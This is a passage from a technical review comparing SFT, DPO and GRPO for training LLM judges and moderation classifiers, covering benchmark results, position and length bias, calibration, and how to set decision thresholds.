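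| Training | Overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 58.9% | 78.5% |
| Synthetic data, round 1 | 83.9% | 69.0% | 82.6% |
| Synthetic data, round 5 | 88.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 85.6% | 70.0% | 86.7% |

Another model, Mixtral, wrote the round 1 judgements, so self-training accounts for only the 4.4-point gain after round 1. Most of that gain came from "Chat Hard", the harder conversational questions, while accuracy on reasoning fell slightly.

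The synthetic errors may explain this. Noticing that an answer addresses the wrong question is a different skill from finding a mistake in a calculation. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used wrong solutions to mathematics problems as the worse answers, one round of training raised reasoning accuracy to 83.0% but left Chat Hard at 58.8%. A team should therefore include in the training data the kinds of error it wants the judge to catch. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the method still depends on human-written questions.

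### Does SFT help less when grading takes reasoning?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) claim in *JudgeLRM* that SFT helps judges less on questions that need more reasoning. They split a human-labelled test set, PandaLM, into five subject areas and compared each area's F1 gain from SFT with its share of questions that need reasoning. The F1 gain was about 4 points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of such questions.

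This is weak evidence. The fitted line has an R² of 0.53, and with five points a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance about 16% of the time. The individual gains are also noisy because each area has only about 100 to 200 questions.

A second plot shows JudgeLRM, a judge trained with GRPO, gaining more in areas that need more reasoning. The R² is 0.95, so this trend is much less likely to be chance than the one in the first plot. But the gain is over the SFT judge according to the caption, and over the untrained model according to the text. Only a gain over the SFT judge would show that RL helps where SFT doesn't.

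The overall scores are better evidence. Both methods started from the same Qwen2.5 models and trained them on the same 100,000 examples, which GPT-4 had labelled. The table gives the share of verdicts that match the test labels.

| Test | Model size | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 labels | 3B | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 labels | 7B | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| PandaLM, human labels | 3B | 70.6% | 77.7% |
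| PandaLM, human labels | 7B | 73.6% | 78.3% |

GRPO had little advantage on the test that resembled the training data, but a clear advantage on the new test with human labels. This suggests that the judge trained with GRPO learned something more general, though GRPO also used more computation.

(The paper's F1 scores suggest a much larger gain for the 3B model on JudgeLM, from 75.1 to 84.6. The two scores were probably calculated differently. JudgeLRM's equals the harmonic mean of its reported precision and recall, while the SFT model's doesn't.)

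Longer reasoning didn't help by itself. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, the 7B judge's F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

### Reinforcement learning against DPO

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with DPO on the same 22,000 synthetic answer pairs. EvalPlanner, the judge trained with DPO, went through two rounds of it. J1 was trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

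| Test | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.0% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 30.2% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |

PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and coding problems. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which are also difficult. A judge that saw each pair in both orders and guessed independently each time would be right both times on 25% of pairs. The 8B judge trained with DPO scored only slightly above 25%.

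J1's advantage was much smaller at 70B. The difference on JudgeBench is 12 pairs, which would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 38 pairs where one judge was right and the other wrong. That seems unlikely, since J1 changed its verdict on about 72 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The result on PPE Correctness is more reliable because that test is much larger.

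The comparison uses the same training pairs but not the same number of judgements sampled during training, so J1's advantage could partly come from extra computation. *JudgePanel* (2026) also notes that neither J1's code nor its trained models are public, which makes the result hard to check.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods starting from the same base models. They first used 707 examples to teach each model to write critiques, then trained it on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. To build the DPO pairs, they trained a second model to write a critique supporting any verdict it was given, and had it support the opposite of the judge's verdict. Each pair therefore had one critique for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict, even on examples that the judge always got wrong.

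| Training on HelpSteer2 | RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | RewardBench, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts only | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| SFT with critiques | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO on sampled judgements, with an SFT term | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| DPO with the second model's critiques and an SFT term | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

On Llama, DPO scored far above SFT, but the verdict-only SFT run probably failed, since it left the model worse than before training (68.8%). On Qwen, verdict-only SFT scored slightly higher than the best DPO run. If DPO had been compared only with SFT on critiques, it would have appeared to gain 3.5 points.

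GRPO scored highest on both models, by 0.9 and 1.8 points. These small margins may be unreliable because the paper appears to contain copying errors. On Qwen, all five scores for PPO, another RL method, are identical to those for SFT with critiques.

### Position bias

Suppose a judge model adds 1 to the log-odds of the better answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. When the better answer comes first, its log-odds are 2.5, and the judge chooses it 92% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.5, and the judge chooses it 38% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the position bias and leaves log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, but it requires running the judge twice.

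Training on both orders affects this bias differently under each method. If the judge outputs only a verdict, SFT pushes against the bias with a strength of 0.62 in the second order and towards it with a strength of 0.08 in the first. For GRPO with large groups, the strengths are 0.48 and 0.26. DPO initially weights both orders equally, so the two pushes cancel and the bias remains.

Sampling can change this for DPO. If the model judges each prompt eight times, 98% of prompts in the second order would get both right and wrong verdicts, compared with 47% in the first. Most preference pairs would therefore train the model against the bias. Balancing the pairs so that "A" and "B" are chosen equally often would remove that correction.

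Whitehouse and colleagues measured how often swapping the answers changed an 8B judge's verdict:

| Judge | PPE, right in both orders | PPE, verdict changed | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 37.3% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 30.5% |
| J1, one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
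| J1, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE, the DPO judge was more likely than any version of J1 to give the same verdict when the two answers swapped places, but that verdict was often wrong. Training J1 on both orders did not make it more consistent on PPE. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders did make it more consistent, and lowered its accuracy in a single order by less than one point. Even the 70B version of J1 changed its verdict with the order on about a fifth of the pairs in each test.

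Repeated SFT doesn't seem to have reduced position bias in the Self-Taught Evaluator. Over five rounds, its average accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both answer orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The share it judged correctly in only one order, calculated from these figures, went from 18% to 21%. Some of these changes may be random, because the judgements were sampled.

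Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 to do this using the same answer pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. The 8B version was correct on 53.8% of PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the ordinary J1 was correct in both orders on 39.1%. This measure favours separate scoring, because a judge that guessed would get about 50% instead of the 25% it would get if it had to be right in both orders. If a tie counts as half a correct verdict, separate scoring gets 58.5%, while the ordinary J1 averages 58.8% over the two orders. On JudgeBench, separate scoring does better at 8B (61.7% against 57.3%) and worse at 70B (68.3% against 70.8%).

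### Length and style bias

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias. If the better answer is the longer one in 60 of 100 test pairs, a judge that always chooses the longer answer will be 60% accurate overall but wrong on all of the other 40 pairs. To reveal this bias, a team should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is shorter. It should also include plenty of these pairs in training.

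Results on EvalBiasBench, which tests for common judge biases, don't show that DPO protects against bias better than SFT does. Wang, Xu and colleagues claim that their DPO-trained judges resist position and length bias, and their 8B judge scored 85.0% on the benchmark, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4o. But the SFT-trained Skywork-Critic also scored 85.0% at 8B, and at 70B it scored 92.5% against 85.0% for the DPO judge. The scores all fall on multiples of 1.25, which suggests a test of 80 items, so the gap at 70B is about six items.

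RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores differences in style. In Whitehouse and colleagues' results, the 8B model scored 54.0% before training, 68.1% with EvalPlanner and 73.4% with J1. The 70B model scored 69.5%, 82.1% and 82.7%. Both methods appear to help, and RL's advantage again almost disappears in the larger model.

### What a trained judge has to beat

General-purpose reasoning models have outperformed these specialised judges on the hardest pairs. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% and J1-70B scored 60.0%. *JudgeBench* (2024) lists OpenAI's o3-mini at 70.6% with low reasoning effort and 80.9% with high effort. That 10-point gain is about three times J1's advantage over the DPO judge at 70B. These general models are now old, so a team should compare its trained judge with a current reasoning model on the same pairs,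 showing the answers in both orders.

A smaller trained judge can still be worthwhile when it has to grade millions of answers, for example to supply rewards for RL. For that purpose, it also has to distinguish between similar answers. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), an untrained Qwen2.5-7B judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. At that rate, if the scores were independent, all eight outputs would receive full marks in about 69% of groups of eight, and GRPO would get no training signal from the judge's scores in those groups. A reward model trained to compare good reasoning with damaged versions of it gave better results.

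*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore evaluates judges on accuracy, how many groups receive a useful signal, and how well the resulting models perform. It also checks whether each critique agrees with its verdict, as GuardAdvisor's reward did.

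## Setting the decision threshold after training

A moderation classifier can give posts scores that are too similar to rank them, like a judge that gives almost every answer full marks. A platform needs a usable score for each post as well as a label, because the threshold on that score determines how many violations it catches and how many false alarms it accepts. Liu and colleagues at Meta choose their threshold on a validation set, to meet a target for precision or recall or to limit the harm from errors.

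If missing an incitement post does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the platform should flag every post with more than a 10% probability of incitement. Ten posts at exactly 10% contain one incitement post on average, so flagging all ten prevents one miss and causes nine false alarms, and the harm prevented equals the harm caused. This rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the posts it scores at 10% are incitement.

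Besides being calibrated, the scores have to rank incitement above other posts. A model that gives every post a 5% probability of incitement is perfectly calibrated on the example platform, but no threshold can separate incitement from the other posts.

F1 at a single threshold doesn't measure this ordering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are incitement, and two models each flag 50 posts, 30 of them correctly. Both models have an F1 of 0.60. The table compares them when the platform flags only the highest-scoring posts.

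| Posts flagged | Incitement found by model A | Incitement found by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Recall at 90% precision | 36% | 18% |

A stricter threshold removes most of model A's false alarms because they score lower than its correct flags. Model B gives some of its false alarms very high scores, so a threshold strict enough to remove them also removes correct flags.

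### Why a rationale pushes the score towards 0 or 1

When the model writes its rationale before the label, the label's probability depends on what the rationale says. Suppose one in ten of the model's rationales for the community-centre post mentions the planned attack, and "incitement" then has a probability of 0.99. The other nine describe an ordinary meeting, and the probability is 0.01. Averaged over all rationales, the probability is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. But the platform normally generates only one rationale, so it gets a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. That score leaves out the model's uncertainty over which rationale to generate.

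Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, traced this by stopping a model after each token of its reasoning and reading the label probabilities. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. They found a similar rise on average across false positives. Some rise in that average is inevitable, because a false positive has to end above 50%, but that doesn't explain why the probabilities came close to 100%.

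### Recall at low false-positive rates

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's SFT data, then tested the same model with and without a written rationale. The table gives averages over nine safety tests.

| Measure | Rationale first | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
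| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

If these rates held on the example platform, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about one false alarm per 1,000 posts. The model would find about ten of the 50 incitement posts without a rationale, with a precision of 91%, but about two with a rationale, with a precision of 66%.

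The model may be more accurate with a rationale partly because the default threshold of 0.5 suits it badly without one. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the model was only 66.6% accurate without a rationale, but its AUC of 0.95 shows that it ranked the items well. A different threshold would probably have raised its accuracy considerably.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce recall at strict thresholds. On CovidQA, where the task is to detect answers that a source text doesn't support, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall with reasoning and 26.6% without it, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Reasoning produced few false alarms on this dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%.

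Chegini and colleagues recommend this average to get the benefits of both modes, but it doesn't always match the better mode. For an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, average recall on the safety tests at a 1% false-positive rate was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the averaged score.

Some pipelines ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but this worked worse than reading the label token's probability. When QwQ-32B answered without reasoning, its average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. On several tests, stated confidence gave a recall of zero, probably because the model used too few distinct numbers to allow a fine threshold.

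### Averaging over rationales, and reflection

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to get better scores from a model that writes its rationale first. One was to sample several rationales and average the label's probability over them. On Task 2, recall at 90% precision was 0.03 higher with one sampled rationale than with a single rationale made of the most probable token at each step. The gain was 0.04 with three samples and 0.05 with four, with no further gain with 32.

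A single sampled rationale already gave 0.03, so most of this gain didn't come from averaging. Averaging added at most 0.02, and with eight samples the gain dropped back to 0.03, so the difference could be noise. Four samples also take four times as much computation as one, and they may not help with the hardest posts. For the community-centre post, all four rationales would miss the planned attack 66% of the time, leaving its score at 0.01.

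The other remedy was the reflection format described earlier, which raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 on Task 3. The starting value implies that false alarms were mixed in with the highest scores, so precision fell below 90% almost immediately as the threshold was lowered. Even without the reflection format, the model had a PR-AUC of 0.77, so it could recognise more than 5% of violations, but at a precision below 90%.

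A small change in the scores can produce such a large jump. Suppose a test set has 100 violations, and the 69 highest-scoring posts are a mix of 60 violations and nine harmless posts. Flagging all 69 gives a precision of 87%, just short of 90%, and stricter thresholds may not do any better. If reflection lowered the scores of three of the harmless posts below the threshold, precision would be 91% and recall at 90% precision would be 60%. The rise in PR-AUC from 0.77 to 0.89 is therefore a better measure of how much reflection improved the ranking.

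It's unclear why reflection made the scores less extreme, since it adds more text before the final label. The model answers narrower questions between its first and final labels, and any answers that conflict with the first label may make it less certain.

### Calibration after DPO and RL

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the calibration of models trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They started each run from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same 35,000 examples, covering seven tasks. Four of the tasks were classification with one-token labels. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. These are the averages for the four classification tasks:

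| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 0.16 |
| SFT | 88.7% | 0.02 |
| DPO | 87.5% | 0.12 |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 0.14 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the SFT and DPO models were each 58% accurate on the tenth of their answers in which they were least confident. The SFT model's average confidence on those answers was 61%, and the DPO model's was 97%. In each of the other nine tenths, the DPO model's confidence rounded to 100%, although its accuracy ranged from 76% to 96%.

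In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO and GRPO failed to correct overconfidence that was already there. The starting model had been through RL and was the most overconfident of all, so the experiment does not support their conclusion that the two methods cause overconfidence. They also set β to 0.05, and the earlier calculation showed that such a small β pushes the model close to certainty even on disputed labels.

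Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference training is a cause of overconfidence. They found that models are usually well calibrated after pretraining but become overconfident on multiple-choice questions after DPO or similar training. However, that training used general chat preferences, not class labels.

### Restoring calibration

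The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. In the earlier example with 90% agreement and β = 0.1, DPO's optimum makes the log-odds ten times too large, so a temperature of 10 would bring the probability back to 90%. Real training stops before the optimum, so the team has to fit the temperature on held-out data. It can also add a fitted constant to the log-odds to correct a shift towards the common label.

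With two labels, these corrections, like logit adjustment, leave the order of the posts unchanged, so the team needs a different remedy if training has damaged that order. On BoolQ, for example, accuracy rose with confidence from 84% to 99% across the SFT model's eight most confident groups, but stayed between 92% and 96% across the DPO model's. The DPO model's confidence is therefore a weaker guide to which answers are right, and changing the temperature can't restore the lost information.

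More SFT can change both the values of the scores and their order. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on questions from the relevant subject, which reduced calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%. One version of their method also groups the training examples by confidence, measures each group's accuracy and trains the model to match its confidence to that accuracy. They warn that once fine-tuning pushes accuracy beyond a certain point, further gains come with worse calibration.

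Xie and colleagues also recommend SFT after RL. In their experiment, it gave the highest accuracy on the classification tasks and the best calibration. But the starting model's RL hadn't targeted those tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier would keep what it had learned about hard posts from DPO or GRPO. A team that tries this should measure recall on rare classes again after SFT.

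Preference pairs can also train a model's confidence estimates directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses pairs that correct these estimates for factual claims in long texts.

### One threshold for several grades

Taobao's search system sorts products into three tiers: "good" for those graded excellent or related, "mid" for mismatches and "bad" for irrelevant products. The conventional approach combines the four grade probabilities into one score with a weighted average, then applies two thresholds, so the team must set at least four numbers by hand.

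Dong and colleagues replaced the formula with a single threshold on cumulative probability. They label a product good if the probabilities of "excellent" and "related" add up to at least the threshold. If not, they add the probability of "mismatch" and label the product mid if the new total reaches the threshold, or bad if it doesn't.

The same method works for moderation labels ordered by severity. The community-centre post has a 10% probability of "incitement" and a 30% probability of "derogatory". Their 40% total exceeds a threshold of 35%, so the classifier treats the post as at least "derogatory", even though "no violation" is the most probable label.

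On Taobao, the sorting method's macro-F1 stayed between 67.0 and 67.2 as the cumulative threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula's macro-F1 ranged from 41.4 to 65.3 as one of its thresholds varied over the same range. Dong and colleagues kept the formula's other three numbers fixed, so a full search might have found a better setting, but the sorting method is still much easier to tune.

The drawback of this stability is that the cumulative threshold gives the team little control between 0.3 and 0.7, although Dong and colleagues want it to control the balance between precision and recall. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased precision on the good tier only from 80.5% to 81.5%, and reduced recall from 90.9% to 89.7%. By these figures, only about 1.6% of products had a total in that range. This model gives the grade before the rationale, so the rationale can't have caused the extreme scores,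 but DPO and GRPO may have.

Xie and colleagues measured how much control better calibration can provide. Their system looked up a document whenever the model's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold. With the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. A platform that sends uncertain posts to human reviewers needs this control to match the number of posts it sends to the time reviewers have.

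### Fitting and comparing thresholds

The team should fit the temperature and threshold on posts that it did not use for training or the final test. These should be a random sample of the platform's posts, so that incitement makes up its usual 5%. If the team adds extra incitement posts, it has to weight them back to that share, as it does for the test. Otherwise, a threshold that gives 90% precision on a set with equal numbers of incitement and other posts would give only 32% on the platform.

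To fit the temperature, the team tries different values and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on these posts. The team can then set the threshold from a precision target or from how serious each kind of error is relative to the other. A team that needs only one threshold for a two-label task can skip the temperature, because ranking the posts by score is enough to choose the threshold.

Each rare class needs its own check. A model that gives every post a zero probability of incitement has a calibration error of only 0.05 for that class, even though it misses every incitement post. The team should instead group posts by their predicted probability of incitement and count how many in each group are incitement. These counts are often small, which makes the estimates imprecise. If 18 of 20 flagged posts are correct, the measured precision is 90%, but its 95% confidence interval runs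 from 70% to 97%. Checking a strict limit on false alarms also requires many harmless posts, since a rate of 0.1% is only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless posts.

SFT, DPO and RL models should then be compared at the same operating point, such as ten false alarms per 1,000 posts. The team sets each model's threshold to meet that limit, then counts how many incitement posts each model finds in the test set. In the polarisation study described earlier, this comparison would show whether DPO on the larger set of pairs had improved the model's ranking or only made it flag more posts. If the models write rationales, each should also get the same number of samples per post, since otherwise one may score higher only because it used more computation.
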